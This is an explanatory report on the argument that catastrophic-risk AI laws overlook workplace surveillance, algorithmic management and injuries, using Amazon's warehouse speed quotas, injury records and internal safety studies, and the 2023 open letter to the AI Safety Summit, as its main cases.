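# The argument that catastrophic-risk AI laws neglect workplace surveillance, algorithmic management and injuries

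## Two kinds of AI law, and how software manages work

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with two kinds of law. Catastrophic-risk laws apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually identify by the computing power used to train them. These laws require the companies that build frontier models to assess, disclose or reduce the risk of rare, very large harms. Other laws apply to a particular use of software, such as dismissing an employee or screening a job applicant, however simple the software is.

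Unions, labour researchers and civil society groups argue that catastrophic-risk laws overlook harm that software already does at work. They point to employers who track workers minute by minute, software that sets and enforces a pace, and the injuries and dismissals that follow. Khan and Bernhardt, researchers at the Labor Center of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (2025) that US policymakers had rarely made effects on workers a central concern, and had more typically focused on consumer privacy and "the existential risks posed by frontier models". They added that this had started to change, with several hundred new bills on technology and work in the 2025 state sessions.

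### How software manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. It relies on electronic monitoring, the automated collection of data on workers' movements, output, communications or bodies. The two tend to be used together, according to Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, a study from the European Commission's research service. Algorithms need data, and an employer who already holds digital data has a reason to process it with software.

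Software manages work in a loop that starts when a device or program collects data on a worker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) gives the examples of cameras in lorry cabs that register whether the driver is paying attention, AI assistants that follow the tone of call-centre conversations, and programs that log keystrokes. Software turns the data into a rate or score and compares it with a target. The result triggers an instruction, a warning, a cancelled shift or a dismissal. The loop then repeats with new data on whether the worker has sped up.

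In a hypothetical warehouse, each picker carries a scanner and has a speed quota (a required amount of work per unit of time, with discipline for those who fall short) of 100 items an hour. One picker works at 104 items an hour but spends half an hour of an eight-hour shift going to the toilet and helping a colleague lift a heavy box. The picker therefore handles 780 items in 7.5 hours. The software divides 780 by the full eight hours, gets 97.5 and puts a flag on the picker's record. Three flags in a month lead to a written warning, and after the third warning the software produces a dismissal letter for a manager to sign.

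The picker beat the quota for every minute spent picking. But the scanner has no button for helping somebody with a box, so it records the help as idle time. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such systems, which track only what they can turn into data and miss other work.

Nothing in this warehouse requires AI, let alone a frontier model. The program counts, divides and compares, which a spreadsheet could do decades ago. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) defines AI as a system that, among other things, infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Amazon's warehouse tracking system is far larger than the invented one, but it uses the same loop.

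The practice also predates the current wave of AI. UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how employers have long timed workers, measured their output and paid them by the piece. Computer scientists were already writing about computerised performance monitoring in 1986. Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Euronews (2025) that algorithmic management had existed in some form since the 1990s and that the coming versions would be more sophisticated and pervasive.

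The main difference between software and a supervisor with a clipboard is that software misses less. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy agenda from the National Employment Law Project, a US advocacy group, lists several new powers that software gives employers. Software can flag infractions that a human manager would probably not have noticed, track time in shorter intervals and add up minor infractions until they justify discipline. A supervisor might never have noticed the picker's half hour, or might have seen the heavy box and let it go. The list describes what the tools make possible, but includes little about how many employers use them that way.

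### How common the tools are

The first figures comparable across countries came from employers. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The survey covered 15 uses of software, and a firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of them. By that measure, 40% of firms in Japan were adopters, a much lower share than in the other five countries. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reported the results for particular uses, from fieldwork in mid-2024 at workplaces of 20 or more people.

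| Use of software | US firms | Firms in the four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |

American and European firms differ much more in whether they use such software to punish workers than in whether they have it. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation, but the OECD's own brief lists regulation as only one possible reason why firms avoid the more consequential tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the practice of consulting staff.

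The headline rates need careful reading, because the OECD itself attributes them to its broad definition, and a firm that times one department counts the same as a firm that times everybody. Still, even managers describing their own tools reported problems. Although 60% of those who use the tools thought their decisions had improved, nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, and 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

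Surveys of workers give lower figures. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, surveyed 1,273 US workers in July 2024. Of these, 69% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, 37% reported monitoring of their productivity, and 40% said that an automated system assigned their schedules or tasks. A Gallup poll in early 2025 found that 42% of US employees thought their employer or clients used technology to monitor their performance, though only 12% reported "a lot" of it. Another 17% were unsure. Workers can be unaware of undisclosed monitoring, or believe they are monitored when they are not.

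Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues drew on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Digital tools monitored the working hours of 37% of workers. Automatic systems allocated shifts to 24% and tasks to 21%. Harsher practices were rarer, with 7% saying that a low score could automatically cancel their shifts and 5% that a device set their speed. These figures are far below the OECD's, partly because the interviewers asked about systems that act with little or no human input and kept monitoring separate from management. The researchers object that the OECD's definition groups firms that only log hours with firms that combine intrusive surveillance with automated scoring. The objection is fair, and the figures on speed and sanctions are more useful than the 90% for judging workplace harm.

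It is harder to establish whether the tools hurt people. Hertel-Fernandez found that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work faster than they felt was safe, and more injuries in the past year. The pattern held after adjustment for differences between workers and workplaces. A single survey cannot show whether the monitoring came before these problems, since employers may monitor dangerous jobs more closely. Monitoring that workers saw as support for their safety or performance was not linked to these problems.

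The links are weaker in Europe. Across the whole EU sample, no correlation between algorithmic management and a working condition exceeded 0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the roughly 7% of workers who are both physically tracked and given automated direction, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, report more stress and less autonomy. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the negative associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, with generally neutral results in western ones. They take this as a sign that labour market institutions can prevent the harm.

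Newer evidence is thin and comes from interested parties. *Türkiye* (2026), published by the global union federation IndustriALL, reports on a survey of Turkish metalworkers. It describes workers who feel that pressure to work quickly pushes them to break safety rules. More than half did not know how the systems that assess them reach decisions. The survey carries less weight than a national sample, but it fits what Hertel-Fernandez found.

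### Regulating the model, the use or the hazard

Catastrophic-risk laws regulate a model by its capability. One such law, California's SB 53 of 2025, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The invented warehouse falls outside such a law both because its program is not a frontier model and because its injuries, such as strained backs, happen to one worker at a time.

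Lawmakers can instead regulate particular uses of AI, such as firing or disciplining workers. Many of the bills that Khan and Bernhardt reviewed would require employers to tell workers when an algorithm contributes to an employment decision, have a human make the final decision, and hear appeals. California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, takes this approach. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, lists it as one of four laws on workplace automation that the state recently passed.

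Several bills use the legal term "automated decision system" for software that makes or assists decisions about people. If the definition covers only AI, the law would not apply to the scan counter. The OECD makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which covers only some algorithmic management tools. The broader American bills cover software that either assists or replaces a human decision, so an employer could not avoid them by having a manager sign the letter. The picker would then get a chance to explain the missing half hour, but the quota would still be 100.

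A law on a hazard regulates the harmful practice itself, such as a work quota. AB 701, California's warehouse quota law, requires employers to disclose quotas to workers and, in UC Riverside's summary, to keep them reasonable enough that the pace of work does not compromise rights and safety. It applies whether the employer enforces the pace with software or with a foreman and a stopwatch. An inspector would check whether a quota of, for example, 100 items an hour leaves workers time to use the toilet. The drawback is that such a law is narrow. A limit on warehouse quotas does not protect a call-centre worker whose employer uses software to score her tone of voice.

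Only laws that regulate AI models or their uses are AI laws in the ordinary sense, and some statutes, including the EU's AI Act, do both. A law on work quotas need not refer to AI at all, so anyone who looks for worker protections only in AI legislation will miss some of them.

Catastrophic-risk laws bind developers, who build AI systems, while workplace laws on uses and hazards mainly bind employers, who are among the deployers that use these systems on people. In practice, more parties are involved. Khan and Bernhardt name the companies that design the technology, the venture capitalists who fund it, the vendors who turn it into products and the employers who install it. A large firm that writes its own software is both developer and deployer.

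The distinction matters a good deal for workplace harm because the deployer makes most of the choices that hurt workers. In the invented warehouse, a vendor supplied a program that counts scans. The employer picked the figure of 100, decided what would happen after three flags, and gave no credit for helping a colleague. The developer could have tested the program for a year without learning any of this. But vendors still shape what employers find easy to do, and Khan and Bernhardt want rules for AI developers too.

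Suppose the employer replaces the scan counter with a product built on a frontier model, which reads the same data and drafts the warnings. A catastrophic-risk law would bind the model's developer, but its duties would still concern disasters. Using the model would not by itself bring the warehouse under the law, and the picker would get the same flag at 97.5.

### Three claims in one complaint

Critics of catastrophic-risk laws often treat three claims as one: that these laws omit workplace harm, that attention to catastrophe causes the omission, and that lawmakers should put workplace harm first. The claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

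Anyone can check whether a frontier-model law omits these workplace issues by reading its thresholds, definitions and duties. But showing that a state's law as a whole omits them requires reading its other statutes too, because the same legislature may have limited speed quotas in one of those.

The causal claim, or distraction argument, is much harder to test, because it depends on whether a legislature less worried about catastrophe would have done more for workers. Khan and Bernhardt's remark about where policymakers had focused is consistent with this claim but does not establish it. They also offer a rival explanation, an unprecedented increase in lobbying by technology companies against AI bills, including bills to protect workers. They note that California's privacy regulator weakened its rules on automated decisions in response to opposition from the technology sector. Those companies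 would have had the same reasons to object even if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

Putting workplace harm first is partly a value judgement about how to weigh injuries that happen every week against a disaster that may never happen but could be immense. It also assumes that the two compete for something scarce, such as committee time, enforcement budgets or public attention. Someone could think that a frontier-model law rightly leaves warehouses to labour law, but that labour law is far too weak. It is also possible to want lawmakers to start with the injuries while doubting that talk of catastrophe has displaced any other issue.

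## Amazon's warehouses: speed quotas, tracking and injuries

Amazon's US warehouses, which employed more than 740,000 people in 2023, are the best-documented case of algorithmic management. The main source is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Over 18 months, committee staff interviewed 135 current and former workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon produced 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff, and no emails. It provided only eight internal documents on the link between speed and injury, all of which committee staff had already identified from testimony in a Washington State case.

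The report reads as an argument against Amazon. In its published reply, Amazon called it a preconceived, one-sided narrative and objected that 135 people, many of them anonymous, cannot represent a US workforce of more than 800,000. That is a fair objection to using the interviews to judge how common a practice is, but it doesn't apply to the internal documents, which Amazon's teams wrote for its managers.

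### Rate, takt time and time off task

Amazon tracks workers at computer workstations with three main measures. One is "rate," the number of tasks per hour. Workers in warehouses with robots told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected up to 350 items an hour from people putting goods into storage and up to 450 from people picking them out. The figure for feeding small packages into a heat-sealing machine was 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

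"Takt time" is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the shift, and stretching, going to the toilet and waiting for a broken machine counted against the average. At a warehouse near St Louis, a worker had a card that allowed 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty.

Amazon records "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason. Once it passes an hour in a shift, Amazon calls it "time off task". In December 2023, a worker at the warehouse in DuPont, Washington, which covers about a million square feet, built up 48 minutes of idle time in one morning and explained that it came from several trips to the toilet. A manager subtracted 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

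Amazon also disciplines workers for being slower than their colleagues. Its system compares each eligible worker's speed over a week with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may receive a write-up. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal. The process covers entry-level staff at fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store and pack goods, once they have worked 160 hours.

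In a warehouse with 200 pickers, ten are always in the slowest 5%, however fast everybody works. In 2020 Amazon limited automatic write-ups to people in that group who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether Amazon had kept this second condition. The condition prevents automatic write-ups in a warehouse where everybody comes close to the target, but without it somebody there is still at risk of one every week.

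Amazon has repeatedly said that it has no fixed quotas. It says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what a site's team is achieving in a given week, and that most people meet them. Its lawyers told the committee that dismissals under the system are very rare. But a worker photographed a whiteboard with hourly targets for each job, and the software for checking on slow workers prompts managers to ask for the worker's rate and takt time. In practice these are speed quotas, even if the numbers change from week to week.

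### The injury record

US employers must log recordable injuries, generally those needing more than first aid. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes the logs for warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee used them to calculate Amazon's injury rate per 100 full-time workers and compared it with Amazon's preferred benchmark, the national average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees.

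| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's injury rate was higher in every year, and the gap was wider against other benchmarks. The 2023 average for US warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. Committee staff also removed Amazon from the national logs and found that its rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

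Staff objected to the large-warehouse benchmark because only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses in the data had at least 1,000 employees. Amazon replied that large warehouses are the right match because the buildings in the comparison average 1,400 employees. Both figures can be true, since a few sites with several thousand people raise the average. A bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of workers in US warehouses of that size, so the benchmark largely compares Amazon with itself.

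The 2023 average of 5.4 is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's rate. If Amazon's large warehouses had the same rate as its warehouses overall, all other large warehouses would need a rate below 1 to produce that average, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's large sites are safer than its small ones, or the government survey behind the average does not match the logs behind Amazon's rate. The comparison with non-Amazon warehouses is more trustworthy because both rates come from the same logs.

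Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2023 its recordable injury rate fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that caused at least a day off work fell by 75%, while deliveries got faster. It argues that this contradicts any trade-off between speed and safety, because fast delivery comes from storing products closer to customers and not from pushing people harder. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens Amazon's argument, because if deliveries can get faster without people working faster, the delivery record is weak evidence about what happens when people do have to work faster.

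Measuring from 2019 also makes the decline look larger, because the injury rate that year was 24% higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the rate fell by only about 10%. Nearly all the improvement since 2019 came in 2020, when Amazon suspended discipline for slow work for several months. The rate in 2023 was almost the same as in 2020.

Musculoskeletal disorders, the injuries most closely tied to repeated movement, did not follow the downward trend. By Amazon's count, they made up 45% of recordable injuries in 2021, 55% in 2022 and 57% in 2023. Multiplying those shares by the rates in the table gives roughly 3.4, 3.8 and 3.7 cases per 100 workers.

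The official count may also be too low. The Senate HELP Committee suspects that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres keep injuries off the official injury log by delaying referrals to doctors. At one type of warehouse without robots, Amazon documented more than 18,000 musculoskeletal disorders from 2018 to 2020, of which 5,775 were recordable. This gap alone doesn't prove underreporting, because minor cases don't belong on the log. Amazon denies hiding injuries and says that an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

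Injuries across US private industry fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*, published in November 2026. A company whose injury rate fell over those three years may therefore only have kept pace with the national trend. In 2023, the first of those years, Amazon's rate fell by 6%, while the average for large warehouses fell by about a fifth. The national figure includes offices, hospitals and building sites, so it cannot show whether warehouse work became safer.

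### Project Soteria

In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon's total injury rate dropped to 40% below its 2019 level. In early March 2020, the company had stopped monitoring work rates and granted unlimited unpaid time off. Two weeks later, it paused automatic write-ups for slow work. An internal team called Project Soteria studied what had caused the drop in injuries and how to sustain it. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, the weight people lifted, customer demand, write-ups and earlier injuries.

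Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some facilities a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and more than doubled after a second write-up or a final warning. The team hypothesized that stress and fear of dismissal explained this. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered an average full-time employee's likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

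Most of these findings are better read as correlations, although the Soteria team called its work a causal analysis. Write-ups go to slow workers, and a worker may be slow because a shoulder already hurts. The write-up would then come before the recorded injury without causing it. Someone in pain is also likely to use up time off, and so would appear in the data with little left. Time off can also reduce injury reports without reducing injuries, if people rest a sore back at home instead of going to the first-aid centre.

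The pause in discipline is better evidence because it applied to everyone at once, regardless of who was slow or hurt. The team concluded that the pause had helped to lower injury rates. But its effect is difficult to isolate, because Amazon changed its rules on monitoring and time off in the same weeks and the pandemic changed much else.

The team asked Amazon's leadership to continue the pause while it did more research, and to test more flexible time off at a few sites. Leadership rejected both requests. According to the team's August 2020 paper, leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

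The team then calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour, up from 282, with injuries held constant, if Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing, an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off and a large increase in write-ups. The increase in write-ups seems to conflict with the team's own finding that injury risk was higher after a write-up. The Senate HELP Committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

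In its reply, Amazon calls the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and says the company never used it. The second claim is doubtful, because Amazon adopted one of the team's recommendations. In August 2020 the team recommended automatic write-ups for the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, and Amazon made that change when it resumed speed discipline in October. It later went back to 5%.

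Soteria's most practical result came from a job-rotation trial at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift in another job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average rate dropped at first from 300 to 260 picks an hour, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one warehouse for about three months, so the halving may rest on a small number of injuries. Still, the result suggests that the loss of output from reducing injuries can be temporary. Amazon says publicly that it rotates jobs at some sites, though several workers told the committee that the programmes were inconsistent or moved them only between the jobs that caused the most injuries.

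### Robots and the second opinion

In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry tall storage units to workers, who put items in or take them out. The units often arrive back to back. In 2022 the Soteria team reported a positive correlation between work rate and recordable injuries in these jobs, and proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between units.

Leadership asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. The team of economists, engineers and applied scientists disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have less skill and more "frailty", meaning a higher intrinsic likelihood of injury. It recommended stopping the proposed trial of slower robots, and Amazon did.

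Core AI's comparison has a serious weakness, which is that it does not show what happens to the same worker when the target rises. Core AI had no data on targets and could not follow individuals over time. Even if fast runners get hurt less often than slow ones, a coach who makes a slow runner go faster can still injure her. Core AI acknowledged in its paper that people might slow down because they were already hurt, and that high targets might lead people to rush and injure themselves. The frailty hypothesis could be partly right, since some people surely are more prone to injury than others, but that would not make the pace safe for them.

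The methodological criticism of Soteria also came two years after leadership refused the 2020 proposals, and the reason on record for that refusal was productivity. Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, testified in 2023 that Soteria had not controlled properly for other factors, and he rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had reduced injuries. Those are reasonable doubts about the 2020 work. Core AI's written analysis covered only the proposal to slow the robots.

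Amazon's Business Intelligence team conducted another internal study, using data from January 2017 to April 2022. The team found a strong correlation between productivity and injury at robotic warehouses that handle smaller items, but a weak one or none in several other parts of the business, and could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it ignored factors such as how long people had worked there.

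All these statistics on robots come from inside the company, and committee staff never saw the underlying data. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that robots bring the next shelf immediately, so workers no longer get a pause between reaches. The trial Amazon cancelled would have tested this directly.

### Project Elderwand

Around 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, tried to work out how many picks a person's lower back could take. For pickers in robotic warehouses, it set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker made 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The Senate HELP Committee interviewed pickers in robotic warehouses, and all of them had targets above the limit, some of them 350 an hour.

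Elderwand estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team also reported that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every extra 100 items in a shift, which would make the reduction only 3% to 4%. Risk falls in both calculations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

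The team wanted to enforce the limit by adapting software that already offered workers a 30-second break every hour. The new version would stop assigning tasks to anyone on course to exceed 1,940 repetitions until they had rested. Elderwand proposed only a preliminary trial to see whether the breaks disrupted operations, and warned that it would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon then decided not to introduce the limit. In its reply, Amazon says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. Testimony that its lawyers passed to the committee gives a narrower reason, that the software could not enforce the limit. If so, the pilot could not show whether limiting repetitions would prevent injuries. Committee staff pointed out that Amazon could have lowered its targets instead. Amazon kept the voluntary 30-second breaks, which according to the Elderwand paper had not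 reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

### The Washington State case

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries tried to establish that Amazon had a legal duty to address the link between work pace and injury. In 2021 and 2022 it issued four citations over three Amazon sites, in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. It classed the March 2022 citation at Kent as wilful because it had already cited Amazon for similar hazards, according to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*. There is no federal ergonomics standard, and the Kent citation relied on the general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. In the citation, the department (2022) suggested rotating jobs, alternating work and rest, and setting each job's pace based on an analysis of ergonomic risk.

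In one of the citations, inspectors wrote that there was "a direct connection" between Amazon's monitoring and discipline systems and musculoskeletal disorders. Eric Frumin, a union health and safety specialist, quoted the citation in testimony that the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats published. According to a press account in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on trial*, a union-backed collection of documents on the case, inspectors at one site found hazards in almost every task they reviewed. Some 40% of the workers they surveyed had worked through pain in the previous seven days, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it.

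Amazon appealed, and in July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations for lack of evidence, according to an Amazon statement reported by Insurance Journal (2024). The judge concluded that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). In October the board refused to review the decision. The department said it would appeal to the superior court, which can try the case again on the same record. At the end of 2024 that appeal was still only planned.

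The ruling is evidence in Amazon's favor. The judge heard months of testimony from both sides, including Amazon's arguments against Soteria, whereas Senate staff heard mainly from workers. But the judge had to decide whether the state had proved that particular jobs were hazardous, and the state's failure to prove this does not establish that the pace is safe. The ruling also shows how hard it is for a regulator to win such a case job by job, even against a company with Amazon's injury rates.

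That ruling does not cover two later citations. In August 2023 the state proposed $85,800 in fines over the pace of work at a warehouse in Spokane, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions* (2023). Three months later the state cited Amazon over the pace it required of delivery drivers in Sumner. Inspectors wrote that drivers had too little time to lift packages the way their safety training required, The Columbian reported in *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*. Amazon appealed that citation too.

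### How much of the harm comes from software

Much of the danger in these warehouses comes from the physical design of the work rather than from software. At one workstation Amazon studied, people lifted packages from a shelf nine inches off the floor. Amazon also created a conveyor-loading job without consulting its own ergonomics engineers, and workers in that job suffered 255 recordable musculoskeletal disorders in nine months. For another job, the company expected redesigned workstations to cut risk factors for back injury by up to 53%. That figure is a forecast, but it suggests that the design of shelves and benches matters at least as much as the pick rate.

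Tracking software makes the pace hard to escape. Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves and to ask for help with heavy boxes, but workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they skipped both because the lost seconds would count against them. The tracking system therefore probably causes injuries that the same target would not cause if it were loosely enforced.

Managers still make many of the decisions, like the one in DuPont who issued a written warning for 34 minutes of idle time. When Amazon paused automatic write-ups for speed in 2020, the pressure to discipline workers remained, and managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety.

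The same software can also make work easier on the body. Amazon says that algorithms now direct people to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Amazon could also have introduced the 10-second gap between robots and Elderwand's compulsory rest by changing the software's settings.

No study of Amazon measures how many injuries are due to software and how many to pace. The evidence best fits the view that repetition and awkward lifting cause the injuries, and that software lets managers demand more repetition from each worker. If so, a lower cap on picks would prevent more injuries than human review of write-ups.

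Amazon's case also raises a doubt about relying on risk assessment, a central duty in catastrophic-risk laws. Amazon both develops and deploys its tracking system. Its own teams assessed the risk to workers more than once and proposed remedies, most of which its leaders rejected. Outsiders learned of the studies only because a witness mentioned them under questioning. A duty to publish such studies might have helped, but a duty only to conduct them would not have slowed the pace of work. The Senate HELP Committee recommended bills on quotas, ergonomics, surveillance and automated discipline, but none on frontier models.

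## The 2023 letter to the AI Safety Summit and the argument it made

More than 100 organisations and individuals called the British government's AI Safety Summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

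Sunak wanted the summit to concentrate on extreme risks. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that two weeks beforehand he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The letter's signatories objected that the summit was a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", and that the makers of those systems were trying to shape the rules. They wrote that the harm was already happening for millions of people. Their first example was "being fired from your job by algorithm". They also listed unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and large technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

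The signatories asked only for the communities most exposed to AI harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. They proposed no law and did not ask Sunak to take frontier models off the agenda. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that AI was already deciding who gets hired and fired, while working people had no seat at the table. In Connected by Data's version of the press release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias.

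Dismissal is the only harm by an employer that the letter mentions. The signatories left out speed quotas, electronic monitoring at work and injuries, so their case for workers was weaker than the evidence allowed. That is understandable, because the coalition also had to speak for artists, borrowers and people under police surveillance.

### The argument in five premises

The letter is short and leaves several steps unstated. With the steps that other critics supply, the argument runs as follows:

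1. Software already harms people, at work and elsewhere, and the harm is documented.
2. AI catastrophe is speculative.
3. Political attention is limited, so attention to catastrophe leaves less for present harm.
4. AI companies gain when rules target future models.
5. The people harmed are absent when governments write the rules.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should deal with present harms first and give the people harmed a part in writing the rules. Some of the premises could be true even if others were false. Workers would have a claim to take part even if catastrophe were likely, and catastrophe could be pure speculation without any company profiting from it.

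Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made most of this argument seven months before the summit letter, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They were responding to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They described the pause letter's concerns as "hypothetical risks" and warned that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. They also wrote that decisions about AI should not be left to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for people including gig workers and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

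The letter's complaint about labour mostly concerns people whose work and data go into AI products, unlike the warehouse case. The letter's main proposal was to make companies that build AI disclose their training data and model designs and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. Those rules would not require an employer that uses a program to count scans to disclose anything new.

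Myers West and Kak, two AI Now researchers, addressed the workplace more directly in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*. They listed "worker-surveillance systems meant to erode autonomy" among present harms, along with wrongly denied health insurance and software that selects military targets. Myers West has also made two versions of the distraction argument. The first, about the pause letter, was a claim about effects. She said that a focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need", according to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She later made a claim about motive, which is much harder to prove, when she called talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*.

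In November 2025, Khan and Bernhardt relied mainly on the first and last premises. They pointed to documented use of workplace technologies in hospitals, call centres, lorry driving, hotels and fast food, and to reports of faster work, automated discipline and the profiling of union organisers. They wanted workers to help decide which technologies companies develop, how employers use them and who gets the gains. Their version of the argument is the hardest to rebut because it doesn't depend on catastrophe being unlikely.

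The argument became prominent again in the autumn of 2026, after AI researchers and then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX warned publicly about losing control of AI. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms, whatever the executives really believed. In *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026), the journalist Paris Marx called fear of AI wiping out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and an effective distraction. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), the sociologist Alex Hanna described AI as a "cudgel against the working class".

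Hanna's version focuses on workers, but Lennard leads with data centres and military AI, and Marx with the resources that data centres consume. A politician could campaign against present harms in 2026 without ever addressing warehouse work.

### Present harm

The letter's first premise holds for work. Amazon's injury logs and internal studies are strong evidence of harm, and Khan and Bernhardt write that Amazon and Uber workers have long documented automated firing, which the letter gives as an example. It is less clear how much of the harm comes from software. The signatories wrote of "many millions of people" but gave no figures for any particular harm.

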